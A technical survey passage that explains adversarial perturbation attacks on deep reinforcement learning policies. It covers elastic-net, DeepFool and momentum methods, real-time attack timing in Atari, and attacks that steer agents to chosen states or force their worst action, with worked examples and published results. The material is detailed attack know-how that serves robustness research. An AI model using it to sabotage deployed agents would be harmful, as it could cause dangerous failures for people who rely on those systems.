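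Carlini and Wagner reported that their attack reached 100% on a similar transfer at κ = 40, so the size of the elastic-net attack's advantage depends on the set-up. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to the shrinkage rule, which they call a more robust version of the Carlini–Wagner step, but they did not separate the rule's effect from the norm's. The direction of the result agrees with early Atari experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which L1-limited perturbations lost very little of their effect on a second policy.

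### The elastic-net settings used on Atari

For Atari policies, Korkmaz sets β to 0.0001 and the learning rate to 0.1, and runs at most 300 iterations. This penalty is very light, because β is a tenth of Chen and colleagues' usual value and the learning rate is ten times theirs. If the Atari code follows the published shrinkage rule, the effective weight at the first step is 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, a hundredth of the weight in the image experiments. On the toy policy without action C, a weight of 0.001 gives (−0.0801, 0.0398), which is nearly the Carlini–Wagner solution.

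The image results support the same conclusion. With β = 0.0001 and their own lower learning rate, Chen and colleagues found that the total change was only 7% smaller than at β = 0 on MNIST and 22% smaller on CIFAR-10. The reset rule has little effect at this setting because its threshold is about one-fortieth of a brightness level in an 8-bit image.

Korkmaz's shared-features paper describes elastic-net perturbations as sparser than Carlini–Wagner ones of similar length, which is true of the method in general. At these settings, though, the penalty may explain little of the difference between the two attacks on Atari. The attacks also use different optimisers and learning rates, and either could change where the search ends and how far past the boundary it goes. Running the elastic-net code at β = 0 and again at β = 0.0001, with everything else unchanged, would separate the effect of sparsity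 from these other differences.

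## DeepFool: stepping to the nearest decision boundary

The Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks use thousands of gradient calculations to search for a small perturbation. If the network's scores were linear, a short formula would give the smallest one directly. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies that formula to deep networks by treating the network as linear around the current input, stepping to the nearest decision boundary of that linear approximation, and repeating until the output changes.

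### The formula for one straight boundary

Suppose a classifier has two classes and computes a single linear score, f(x) = w·x + b. It outputs one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative, so the decision boundary is where f(x) = 0. Adding a perturbation r changes the score by w·r. To reach the boundary, the attacker needs

w·r = −f(x)

Any part of r at right angles to w adds length without changing the score. The shortest solution therefore points along w, and the equation fixes its size:

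r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

The length of this perturbation is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. It is short when the score is close to zero or changes steeply with the input.

### The runner-up action and the nearest action

With several classes, there is a boundary between the current class and each of the others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the distance to every one and stepped to the closest. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write the same rule with Q-values. For every action a other than the preferred action a*, the attacker computes

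w_a = ∇ₛQ(s, a) − ∇ₛQ(s, a*)
d_a = ( Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) ) / ‖w_a‖₂

Here d_a is the distance to the point where a and a* tie. The attacker picks the action with the smallest d_a and adds

r = ( Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) ) · w_a / ‖w_a‖₂²

On the toy policy at (0.5, 0.5), where A is the preferred action, the calculation is short:

| Action | Gap to A | Gradient difference | Length of that difference | Distance |
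|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.2 | (−2, 1) | 2.24 | 0.089 |
| C | 0.3 | (−5, 0) | 5 | 0.060 |

B is the runner-up, the action with the second-highest Q-value. C is the nearest action, the one whose boundary is closest. C's Q-value is further below A's than B's is, but a step in the right direction closes C's gap more than twice as fast. DeepFool therefore steps by (−0.06, 0) to the boundary with C. The Carlini–Wagner attack reached the same solution. DeepFool computes three gradients to find it, one for each Q-value.

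An attack that aims at the runner-up, B, does worse here. The shortest step to a tie between A and B is 50% longer and, as in the Carlini–Wagner example, makes the agent take C anyway. The runner-up is easy to confuse with the nearest class because some attacks described as untargeted aim at the second-most-likely class, as Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. The library that Papernot and colleagues describe also lets the user set how many classes DeepFool tests. An attacker who saves time by testing only the highest-scoring alternatives can miss the nearest one, as would happen on the toy policy if DeepFool tested only B.

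### Repeating the step when the boundary curves

A deep network's Q-values are not linear, so the first step usually lands near the boundary rather than on it. The attacker recomputes the Q-values and gradients at the new observation, finds the nearest boundary again (possibly with a different action) and takes another step. The attacker repeats this until the policy's action changes, and the perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

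With two classes, DeepFool's iteration is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The steps can end exactly on the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. On the toy policy, the scaled perturbation is (−0.0612, 0). The Q-values are then 1.378 for A and 1.384 for C, so the agent takes C.

DeepFool is greedy because each step is the shortest for the current linear approximation, but the sum of the steps is not guaranteed to be the shortest overall. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) proved in *SuperDeepFool* that, in the two-class case, the steps converge to the boundary if the boundary is close enough and the gradient never becomes too small or changes too quickly. Their result does not guarantee that the attack reaches the nearest point on the boundary.

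DeepFool's perturbation can be more than twice as long as necessary. Suppose a policy has two actions, and after a perturbation (u, v) the preferred action leads by 1 − u − 4v². At (0, 0), the gradient of the lead has no v component, so DeepFool changes only u and stops at (1, 0), a distance of 1. The nearest boundary point is about (0.125, 0.468), at a distance of 0.48. DeepFool misses it because the gradient at the start does not capture the boundary's curvature.

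The same approach works for other norms. For the L∞ norm, the attacker divides each gap by the sum of the absolute values in w_a, then shifts every input by the resulting amount in the direction of the sign of its entry in w_a. On the toy policy, the distances become 0.067 for B and 0.060 for C, which are the values of ε at which FGSM would make each action tie with A. In effect, this version calculates the ε that an attacker using FGSM has to guess.

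### How small the perturbations are

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and with an older penalised search, named L-BFGS after the optimiser it uses. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image and averaged over the test images:

| Network and images | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 in 110 ms | 1.0 in 20 ms | 0.25 in over 4 s |
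| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 in 1,100 ms | 0.12 in 180 ms | 0.024 in over 50 s |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 in 800 ms | 0.047 in 80 ms | not reported |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. It was slower than FGSM but far faster than L-BFGS, which produced slightly larger perturbations.

The gap with FGSM comes partly from the experimental set-up. DeepFool found a separate perturbation size for each image, while FGSM used one ε for all of them, large enough to make the network misclassify 90%, so easy images got larger perturbations than they needed. FGSM also changes every pixel by the same amount, which increases the perturbation's Euclidean length. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead measured the largest pixel change, using the L∞ version of DeepFool, the LeNet figures were 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for FGSM, a ratio of 2.6 instead of 5.

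These results date from before the Carlini–Wagner attack, and DeepFool no longer counts as accurate. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues (one of whom helped to invent DeepFool) give the median perturbation length and the average number of gradient calculations for ordinarily trained networks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 length | CIFAR-10 gradients | ImageNet length | ImageNet gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
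| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 0.31 | 23 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 | 90,000 | 0.21 | 82,667 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 0.09 | 37 |

They traced the excess length to two causes. First, DeepFool stops at the first point where the class changes, which may lie well inside the new region. On a ResNet-18 network, they could typically shrink its perturbations by about a tenth before the attack began to fail. The second and larger cause is the perturbation's direction. The shortest perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, so the cosine of the angle between it and the boundary's normal is 1. DeepFool's average cosine was 0.89 on the small LeNet network but only 0.14 on ResNet-18.

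SuperDeepFool corrects the direction of the perturbation after DeepFool crosses the boundary. It computes the gradient difference there and projects the perturbation onto it. If the resulting point is back in the original class, it repeats the process from there. This raised the cosine on ResNet-18 to 0.72. It would not help in the example with 1 − u − 4v², because the perturbation (1, 0) already meets the boundary at a right angle. The shortest perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle, but longer ones can too.

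An independent benchmark also ranks DeepFool low. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 attack implementations and scored each by how close its perturbations came to the smallest that any of them found. With perturbations measured by Euclidean length, the best attack scored 92.9% on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, four of them defended. DeepFool scored 40.6% in the Foolbox library and 32.3% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The Toolbox version also failed on about 15% of images, compared with 1.4% for the Foolbox version, and used 1,341 gradient passes per image, compared with 255.

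That difference matters for the Atari results because Korkmaz's 2024 study used DeepFool on Double DQN policies but lists settings only for the other three attacks. Without knowing the library, iteration limit and overshoot, another researcher can't be sure of producing the same perturbations.

### Stopping just past the tie

The same confidence setting κ has different effects in different games because their Q-values differ in scale. DeepFool has no such setting, and the scale of the Q-values does not affect its perturbation.

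The drawback is that the new action leads the old one by very little. On a linear policy, a 2% overshoot gives the new action a lead equal to 2% of the old action's original lead over it, or 0.006 on the toy policy. Rounding the pixels or applying the perturbation to a slightly different network can eliminate such a small lead, as with the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 0. A larger overshoot makes the change of action more robust but increases the size of the perturbation.

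Stopping at a tie achieves little against agents that sample actions from the policy's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. If the toy policy's scores fed a softmax, DeepFool's perturbation would lower the probability of A only from 0.39 to 0.34, and the agent would still choose A about as often as C.

### Attacking an agent in real time

An Atari game runs at 60 frames per second. Tekgul and Marchal subtracted a DQN's response time in Pong from the time between frames and found that an attacker has 0.0163 seconds per frame. FGSM took 0.0013 seconds on their computer. They argue that attacks which solve an optimisation problem for each observation are too slow, as Kos and Song did in 2017.

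Whether DeepFool meets the deadline depends on how many iterations it needs. Pong has six actions, so each iteration needs six gradients. At 0.0013 seconds per gradient, two iterations would take 0.0156 seconds and just meet the deadline, while three would take 0.0234 seconds and miss it. Nine rounds of 1,000 Carlini–Wagner steps would take about 12 seconds. These are rough estimates, since an attacker can compute several gradients in parallel and newer hardware is faster. However, a game with 18 actions would triple the work per DeepFool iteration. DeepFool's running time also varies between observations, because the number of iterations depends on how the boundary curves.

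Even if computed quickly enough, a DeepFool or FGSM perturbation changes all four frames in an observation. The agent has already stored three of them by the time the newest arrives, so the attacker would have to rewrite the agent's memory. Tekgul and Marchal consider this unrealistic because an attacker with that access would not need adversarial perturbations. Changing only the newest frame avoids the problem but generally requires a larger change to that frame. Tekgul and Marchal instead run DeepFool in advance to build a single perturbation that they reuse across states.

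### Why the nearest action may be harmless

If the Q-values are accurate, the gap between the Q-values of a* and another action is the return the agent loses by taking that action once and then playing normally. This gap is also the numerator of d_a, so, other things being equal, DeepFool steers the agent towards the mistake that loses the least return.

Suppose one alternative action would lose the agent 0.01 points and lies 0.02 away, while another would lose it 2 points and lies 0.05 away. DeepFool stops at the first, even if the attacker's budget is 0.06, enough to reach either. In the toy policy, DeepFool picks the more harmful action only by chance, since switching to C loses the agent 0.3 and switching to B loses it 0.2. In Pong, several of the six actions move the paddle identically, so a perturbation can change the action without changing the game.

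Paiton and colleagues found that, around CIFAR-10 images, the decision boundary is almost as close in many other directions as in the nearest one. They also found that adversarial training usually increased the number of different classes across those boundaries. If policies have a similar geometry, an attacker could often use a slightly longer perturbation to reach a more damaging action than the one across the nearest boundary.

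Standard DeepFool doesn't offer that option, because the attacker can't choose which action replaces a*. Stepping towards a chosen action's boundary doesn't reliably fix this. On the toy policy, a step to the line where A and B tie lands in C's region, and the next step, to the line where B and C tie, lands back in A's. The steps converge on (−0.06, 0.08), the smallest perturbation that ties B with both A and C, but each one removes only about 30% of the remaining distance. For an attacker who wants a particular harmful action, the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack works better because it accounts for all the rival actions at once.

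## Momentum attacks: raising the loss within a fixed budget

DeepFool looks for a small perturbation. In a momentum attack, as in FGSM, the attacker instead fixes the budget and looks within it for the perturbation that fits the policy's preferred action a* worst:

maximise J(s′, a*)
subject to ‖s′ − s‖∞ ≤ ε

J is FGSM's cross-entropy loss, −log p(a*). Momentum changes how the attacker chooses the direction of each step in iterated FGSM.

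The objective has no penalty for length, so the perturbation is rarely the shortest that would work. On the toy policy, a budget of 0.1 moves the observation to (0.4, 0.6), where A, B and C have Q-values of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. The agent takes C, but the perturbation's length is 0.141, more than twice the 0.06 needed. The extra length is useful against an agent that samples its actions, because it lowers the probability of A to 0.30, compared with 0.34 after DeepFool.

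FGSM, iterated FGSM and the momentum attack all end at that point because the gradient of J on the toy policy, (−2p_B − 5p_C, p_B), has the same signs whatever the probabilities are. Momentum makes a difference only if the gradient changes sign along the way, as it often does in a deep network.

### Adding up the gradients

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, took the idea from neural-network training, where an optimiser often keeps a running sum of past gradients to smooth its path. Their attack, MI-FGSM, starts from s₀ = s and g₀ = 0 and repeats two lines T times:

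gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇J(sₖ, a*) / ‖∇J(sₖ, a*)‖₁
sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)

The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous gradient sum carries into each step. At μ = 0 the method is iterated FGSM, and at μ = 1 every past gradient has equal weight. With the step size α = ε/T, the perturbation cannot exceed the budget, so the attack needs clipping only to keep pixel values valid.

Suppose the first two normalised gradients are (0.8, 0.2) and (−0.3, 0.7). With steps of ε/2, iterated FGSM raises both inputs, then lowers the first and raises the second, ending with a perturbation of (0, ε). With μ = 1, the accumulated gradient at the second step is (0.5, 0.9), so the momentum attack raises both inputs again and ends at (ε, ε). It does the same for any μ above 0.375.

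Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm before adding it to the running sum keeps large gradients from dominating small ones. Iterated FGSM doesn't need this step because it takes the sign of each gradient separately, which discards the gradient's size. Without the division, if two successive gradients were (0.008, 0.002) and (−3, 7), as can happen when the network starts out confident, the first would have almost no influence on the sum.

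In this example, to first order and measured in normalised gradients, the second step of iterated FGSM raises the loss on the attacked network by α(0.3 + 0.7) = α, while the momentum step raises it by only α(−0.3 + 0.7) = 0.4α. Momentum can still help over several steps, by carrying the input past a poor local maximum, or on a different network that lacks the bend that made the gradient reverse.

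### What momentum gained on images

The second benefit is the one that made the method popular. Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception v3, an image classifier, and applied them to other networks. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ten steps, μ = 1 and a budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. These are the shares of images that each network misclassified:

| Network | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | MI-FGSM |
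|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Iterated FGSM beat FGSM on the network it attacked but transferred worse to other networks, and its transfer rate fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, with the attacked network in the role of the training data. Adding momentum removed the trade-off between attack strength and transfer. When they varied μ from 0 to 2, transfer peaked near μ = 1. The momentum method won both the targeted and untargeted attack tracks of a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference.

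Dong and colleagues mention two possible explanations. Momentum makes successive steps point in more similar directions, which may keep the attack away from weak spots that only one network has. The steps also cancel each other less, so the perturbation has a greater Euclidean length, which is 1.41ε instead of ε in the two-input example. Comparing attacks at equal ε therefore cannot show whether a better direction or a longer perturbation is responsible.

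Attacking several networks at once helped even more. Dong and colleagues computed perturbations from the averaged logits of three networks and tested them on a fourth, Inception v3. Iterated FGSM fooled it on 72.1% of images, and MI-FGSM fooled it on 87.9%. The best momentum attack computed from a single substitute network fooled it on 69.8%, slightly less than the three-network attack without momentum.

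### Later versions

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, added a look-ahead to the momentum attack. The accumulated gradient will move the image in a known direction, so their attack, NI-FGSM, takes the new gradient at a point further along that direction. It transferred better than MI-FGSM at the same number of steps. NI-FGSM perturbations computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 52.6% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Averaging the gradient over dimmed copies of the image, a separate idea from the same paper, raised the rate to 76.0%, a much larger gain than researchers usually get from the look-ahead.

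Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) compared many of the later versions in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*. They computed perturbations on a ResNet-34 with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, then tested them on Inception v3 and on Swin-T, a transformer. The last column is the Fréchet inception distance, a statistical measure of how much the perturbed images differ from the clean ones.

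| Attack | Inception v3 | Swin-T | Distance from clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 20.6% | 13.5% | 11.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 36.8% | 26.0% | 30.3 |
| NI-FGSM | 38.1% | 27.4% | 31.6 |
| AdaMI | 38.4% | 28.0% | 34.6 |
| VMI-FGSM | 48.4% | 36.4% | 40.5 |
| PGN | 59.5% | 44.8% | 56.4 |
| NCS | 62.8% | 49.5% | 60.7 |
| AdaNCS | 64.5% | 52.2% | 63.5 |

Every attack here had the same ε, but those that transferred better also changed the images more. VMI-FGSM, PGN and NCS sample gradients at several points around the current image, which takes time. On the same hardware, NCS took 288 seconds on a job that MI-FGSM finished in 21.

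Tao and colleagues developed two attacks, AdaMI and AdaNCS. They object to the sign function in MI-FGSM because a sign step has the same size however small the gradient is, so the attack can keep jumping back and forth over a maximum. AdaMI instead divides each entry of the accumulated gradient by the square root of a running average of its past squares. Tao and colleagues proved that AdaMI converges if the loss is concave within the budget, but a deep network's loss isn't guaranteed to be concave there, and the measured gain over MI-FGSM is small.

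### The Nesterov attack on policies

The look-ahead reached reinforcement learning with Korkmaz (2020), in *Nesterov Momentum Adversarial Perturbations in the Deep Reinforcement Learning Domain*, a paper for a workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference. Korkmaz restated the update in 2024. It differs from NI-FGSM in three of its four parts:

| Part of the update | NI-FGSM, for images | Korkmaz's version, for policies |
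|---|---|---|
| Point at which the attacker takes the gradient | sₖ + αμgₖ | sₖ + μvₖ |
| Accumulated gradient | μgₖ + gradient / its L1 norm | μvₖ + gradient / its L1 norm |
| Step | α · sign(gₖ₊₁) | α · vₖ₊₁ / ‖vₖ₊₁‖₂ |
| Clipping | to within ε of the original | none in the formula |

Unlike NI-FGSM, the policy version does not multiply the look-ahead by the step size α. In the two-input example with μ = 1, NI-FGSM would take its second gradient at s₁ + α(0.8, 0.2), within one ordinary step of s₁. The policy version would take it at s₁ + (0.8, 0.2), far outside any reasonable budget. The shift is much smaller for an Atari observation, which has 28,224 inputs. With μ = 0.1, the second look-ahead is a shift whose absolute values sum to 0.1. Its Euclidean length is about 0.0006 if the gradient is spread evenly over all inputs, and 0.1 if it falls on a single pixel. The look-ahead distance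 therefore depends on how concentrated the gradient is and has no fixed relation to the budget.

NI-FGSM has the opposite problem if one takes its formula literally, because its look-ahead is so small that it could hardly improve transfer. On an ImageNet input of 268,203 numbers, the accumulated gradient has an L1 norm of at most 10 after ten steps, so with α = 1.6 brightness levels, the look-ahead shifts the average pixel by less than 0.0001 of a level. Dividing by the mean absolute gradient instead of the sum would make the look-ahead 268,203 times longer, and the gain that Lin, Song and colleagues measured suggests that they did something like this. The choice makes no difference for MI-FGSM, which uses only the signs of the accumulated gradient, and a constant factor doesn't change them.

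The sign step changes every input by α. The policy version changes each input in proportion to its accumulated gradient and gives the whole step a Euclidean length of α. For the accumulated gradient (0.5, 0.9), the sign step is α(1, 1) and the policy step is α(0.49, 0.87). The policy version concentrates the perturbation on the inputs that most affect the loss, and it matches the L2 version of MI-FGSM that Dong and colleagues had already given.

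The policy version needs clipping only when the attacker sets the step size α above ε/T, because T steps of Euclidean length ε/T can't move the observation more than ε in total.

### The settings used on Atari

For Atari, Korkmaz sets ε to 0.001 and the decay factor to 0.1, but does not list the number of steps or their size.

A decay of 0.1 leaves very little momentum. The latest gradient has a weight of 1 and the one before it 0.1, and all gradients before the latest together supply at most a tenth of the total weight. In the two-input example, the accumulated gradient becomes (−0.22, 0.72), so the step on the first input reverses just as it would without momentum. The attack in these Atari studies is therefore close to plain iterated gradient steps of fixed Euclidean length, and its results provide little evidence about momentum with a decay of 1, as image researchers use it.

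Korkmaz reports that the settings produce the largest drop in return. If a search over decay factors did favour a value as low as 0.1, then accumulating gradients does not help much in a white-box attack on these policies. That would agree with the image results, where iterated FGSM succeeded almost every time without momentum. A published sweep of the decay factor on Atari, like the one Dong and colleagues ran on ImageNet, would show how much momentum helps.

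The budget is ambiguous too. If 0.001 is the largest change to any pixel, it matches the budget with which Huang and colleagues halved many Atari scores in 2017, and the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of up to 0.168. If 0.001 is the Euclidean length, as the form of the step suggests, the perturbation is at least 168 times shorter than that maximum and changes the typical pixel by about six millionths of the brightness range. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem in their L2 experiments by multiplying ε by the square root of the number of input values. Anyone repeating the Atari attack has to guess the convention, the step count and the step size.

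### ACADIA: momentum and adaptive steps for policies

Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues (2022), in *ACADIA*, ran a cleaner test of momentum on policies. ACADIA consists of three attacks that share a random start, in which the attacker shifts every input up or down by α at random before taking the first gradient. The attacks then differ only in how they turn gradients into steps:

- iACADIA follows the sign of the current gradient.
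- miACADIA follows the sign of the accumulated gradient, as MI-FGSM does.
- aiACADIA uses the Adam optimiser. It keeps a running average of the gradients and another of their squares, divides the first by the square root of the second, and drops the sign function, so each input gets its own step size.

Ali and colleagues attacked every observation with full access to the policy, using ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 20 steps. This ε is about 31 times the Atari value of 0.001, if both are per-pixel limits. At this step size, the change to an input can grow from zero to ε in four steps, so 20 steps are enough to reach the limit even after a few reversals in direction.

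In untargeted attacks on ordinary DQN policies, all three methods changed the action at least 99% of the time in Pong, BankHeist and RoadRunner, so the results barely distinguished them. Targeted attacks, in which the attacker had to force a randomly chosen action, distinguished them better. RADIAL-DQN policies are DQN policies trained to resist perturbations.

| Policy and game | iACADIA | miACADIA | aiACADIA |
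|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DQN, BankHeist | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 76% | 98% | 97% |
| RADIAL-DQN, Pong | 73% | 78% | 75% |
| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 79% | 90% | 92% |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 91% | 95% | 96% |

Momentum raised the success rate by 4 to 22 percentage points in all four cases that left room for improvement. Adding adaptive step sizes made almost no further difference. The random start also mattered in at least one game. In untargeted attacks on the resistant Pong policy, MI-FGSM, which has no random start, changed the action 75% of the time, compared with 99% for miACADIA.

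The Carlini–Wagner attack did very badly against the resistant policies. With 1,000 steps, it made the agent take the randomly chosen target action 16% of the time in Pong, 5% in BankHeist and never in RoadRunner. An attack that did nothing would score about 17% in Pong, which has six actions, and about 6% in BankHeist, which has 18, because the target would sometimes be the action the agent was going to take anyway. These policies do take other actions in other situations, and the Carlini–Wagner attack has no size limit, so perturbations that work must exist. The search probably failed to find them, perhaps because the constant c was too small, so the comparison is weak evidence that momentum attacks are stronger.

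Ali and colleagues also timed the attacks on an ordinary two-processor cloud machine, using a DQN in Pong:

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6 ms | 6.3 ms |
| iACADIA | 82 ms | 98 ms |
| miACADIA | 126 ms | 125 ms |
| aiACADIA | 138 ms | 141 ms |
| Carlini–Wagner, 1,000 steps | 716 ms | 963 ms |

They regard anything under 140 ms as realistic for a live attack. That is a long time in Atari, where a new frame arrives about every 17 ms. Even if the agent acts only once every four frames, as is common, the attacker has about 67 ms. On this machine only FGSM would be fast enough, though a graphics processor would be much faster. Momentum adds 44 ms to the untargeted attack, probably because of how it was coded, since the method requires only a few extra sums and multiplications. In Tao and colleagues' timings on a graphics processor, MI-FGSM took 20.9 seconds and iterated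 FGSM took 20.7.

### Whether the transfer gain holds for policies

ACADIA is a white-box attack, so its results concern a setting where momentum showed little benefit on images. Momentum attacks became popular because they transfer better to networks the attacker cannot inspect, and none of these experiments on policies measures that benefit. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen ran both MI-FGSM and the Nesterov version on seven Atari games, but to test a detector. Korkmaz's shared-features study transfers perturbations between states, games and training algorithms, but uses directions from the Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks. Huang and colleagues found in 2017 that transferred FGSM perturbations lower Atari scores, but FGSM takes only one step, so momentum would have no effect on it.

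There is reason to expect a smaller gain than on ImageNet. Tao and colleagues note that transfer attacks perform similarly on CIFAR-10 and differ clearly only on ImageNet, possibly because larger inputs make it easier for an attack to overfit the network it was computed on. An Atari observation is between a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 numbers) and one of their ImageNet inputs (150,528 numbers) in size.

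A researcher could run this experiment with little compute by training two DQNs on the same game from different starting weights. They would compute perturbations on one DQN with momentum decay factors of 0 and 1, scale them to the same Euclidean length, and measure how much each perturbation lowers the other DQN's return. Using equal lengths would separate the effect of a perturbation's direction from that of its size, which the image comparisons do not do. Adding several substitute policies would show whether averaging over them matters more than momentum, as it did on ImageNet, although the attacker would first have to put the policies' Q-values on a common scale.

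## From one wrong action to a lost episode: when to perturb and which action to force

Carlini–Wagner, elastic-net, DeepFool and momentum attacks each perturb a single observation. An attacker who wants to lower the return over a whole episode must also decide which observations to perturb and which wrong actions to cause.

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and a wrong action loses the agent 10 points at two of them and 0.01 points at each of the other 98. An attacker who changes every action takes away 20.98 points. Perturbing only the two 10-point steps takes away 20 points, about 95% of the total, with a fiftieth of the perturbations. An attacker who succeeds at the other 98 steps and fails at those two changes 98% of the actions but does less than 5% of the damage.

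This calculation treats the loss from each mistake as fixed, but an early action also affects which states the agent reaches later. Suppose an agent first chooses between stopping with 5 points and continuing to a second choice, where the right action is worth 10 points and the wrong one −10. Without an attack, it continues and scores 10. An attacker who perturbs only the second observation lowers the score to −10. An attacker who forces the wrong action at every step makes the agent stop with 5 points, before it reaches the choice where it would lose much more.

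*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses small examples of this kind to prove that four common per-step rules can miss the strongest attack. The rules are to make the best action less likely, to make the worst action more likely, to lower the average Q-value of the agent's actions, and to change the action probabilities as much as possible.

### Attacking when the agent expects to score

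Kos and Song tested a timing rule on the Pong agent they had used to compare FGSM with random noise. An A3C agent has a second output, which estimates the return it will get from the current state. To disturb the agent when it is close to scoring, the attacker computes this estimate on the clean frame and adds an FGSM perturbation, with ε = 0.001, only if the estimate is above 1.4.

The rule led to about 120 perturbations per episode. Perturbing every tenth frame took about 125 but did much less damage. In another test, Kos and Song perturbed every frame but computed a new perturbation only every ten frames, reusing it in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. Reuse could make slow methods such as the Carlini–Wagner attack more practical, though Kos and Song tried it only with FGSM.

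A high value estimate is only a rough sign that the next action matters. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the estimate is high because the agent is certain to score, but no action can change the result. When the agent faces a difficult shot, the estimate may be low even though the agent's next action decides the point.

### Attacking when the agent has a strong preference

Lin and colleagues stated the timing problem in full. For an episode of L steps, the attacker chooses a perturbation δ_t and a switch b_t, which is 0 or 1, for every step t:

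minimise the expected return when the agent observes s_t + b_t δ_t
subject to: b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

Γ is the number of perturbations the attacker may use. There are 2^L ways to set the switches, and each perturbation can change all later observations, so solving the problem exactly is impractical. Lin and colleagues instead measured how strongly the policy prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

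c(s) = max_a π(a|s) − min_a π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. For a DQN, the probabilities are a softmax of the Q-values. The attacker perturbs the observation only when c(s) is at least a threshold β, so a higher β means fewer perturbations.

Lin and colleagues created the perturbation with a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, using the least-preferred action as the target. They measured the perturbation's size by the largest change to any pixel and stopped the search once this was below 0.007, a little under two brightness levels in an 8-bit image.

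They tested the method on DQN and A3C agents in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. On average, perturbing 25% of the steps reduced the score as much as perturbing all of them. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in every game except Pong.

For a DQN, the preference reflects the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. If the Q-values are accurate, this gap is the expected return the agent loses by taking the worst action once. But the softmax makes the threshold depend on the scale of the rewards. On the toy policy, with Q-values of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2, c is 0.10. Multiplying the Q-values by ten leaves every action unchanged but raises c to 0.80, so an attacker with a threshold of 0.5 would go from never perturbing this observation to always perturbing it. As with the confidence κ, a value of β that works in one game may be useless in another.

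### Steering the agent to a chosen state

The same paper describes an "enchanting attack", in which the attacker tries to bring the agent to a particular state after H steps. A car, for example, might end up in front of an obstacle. The attacker first trains a video model to predict future frames from the current one and a sequence of actions. At each step, the attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences and uses the video model to predict where each one leads.
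2. The attacker keeps the 400 that end closest to the target, samples new sequences that resemble them, and repeats.
3. A Carlini–Wagner perturbation makes the agent take the first action of the best sequence.
4. The attacker observes the real next state and plans again, which limits the harm from a failed perturbation or a bad prediction.

For targets fewer than 40 steps ahead, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model was less accurate. Lin and colleagues generated the targets by taking random actions from the starting state, so the test measured how well an attacker could steer the agent, but not how much harm that could do.

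### Forcing the worst action

Lin and colleagues targeted the agent's least preferred action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) builds this idea into its definition of an adversarial attack, which is a perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the action with the lowest Q-value, a_w. The attacker therefore minimises −log p(a_w), the targeted form of FGSM's loss. The untargeted form only pushes the agent away from its preferred action, possibly towards a harmless one.

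On the toy policy, C has the lowest Q-value, and both objectives make the agent choose it once ε exceeds 0.06. The worst-action version of FGSM lowers y instead of raising it, which keeps B's score down. At ε = 0.1, C leads the next-best action by 0.2, compared with 0.1 under ordinary FGSM.

Pattanaik and colleagues computed the gradient direction and tried several random distances along it, rather than taking one step of fixed size. For each distance, they found the action the agent would take and looked up that action's Q-value on the clean observation. They kept the perturbation that led to the lowest Q-value. This check catches steps that lower the loss without causing a worse action.

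They tested the attack on double DQN agents in two small control tasks, cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and mountain car (driving an underpowered car up a hill). The gradient attack with the check lowered the reward most, followed by random noise with the same check and then FGSM. However, cart-pole has only two actions, so making the best one less likely is the same as making the worst one more likely. The advantage over FGSM in that task must therefore come from the check, the choice of distances or how the perturbation's size is measured.

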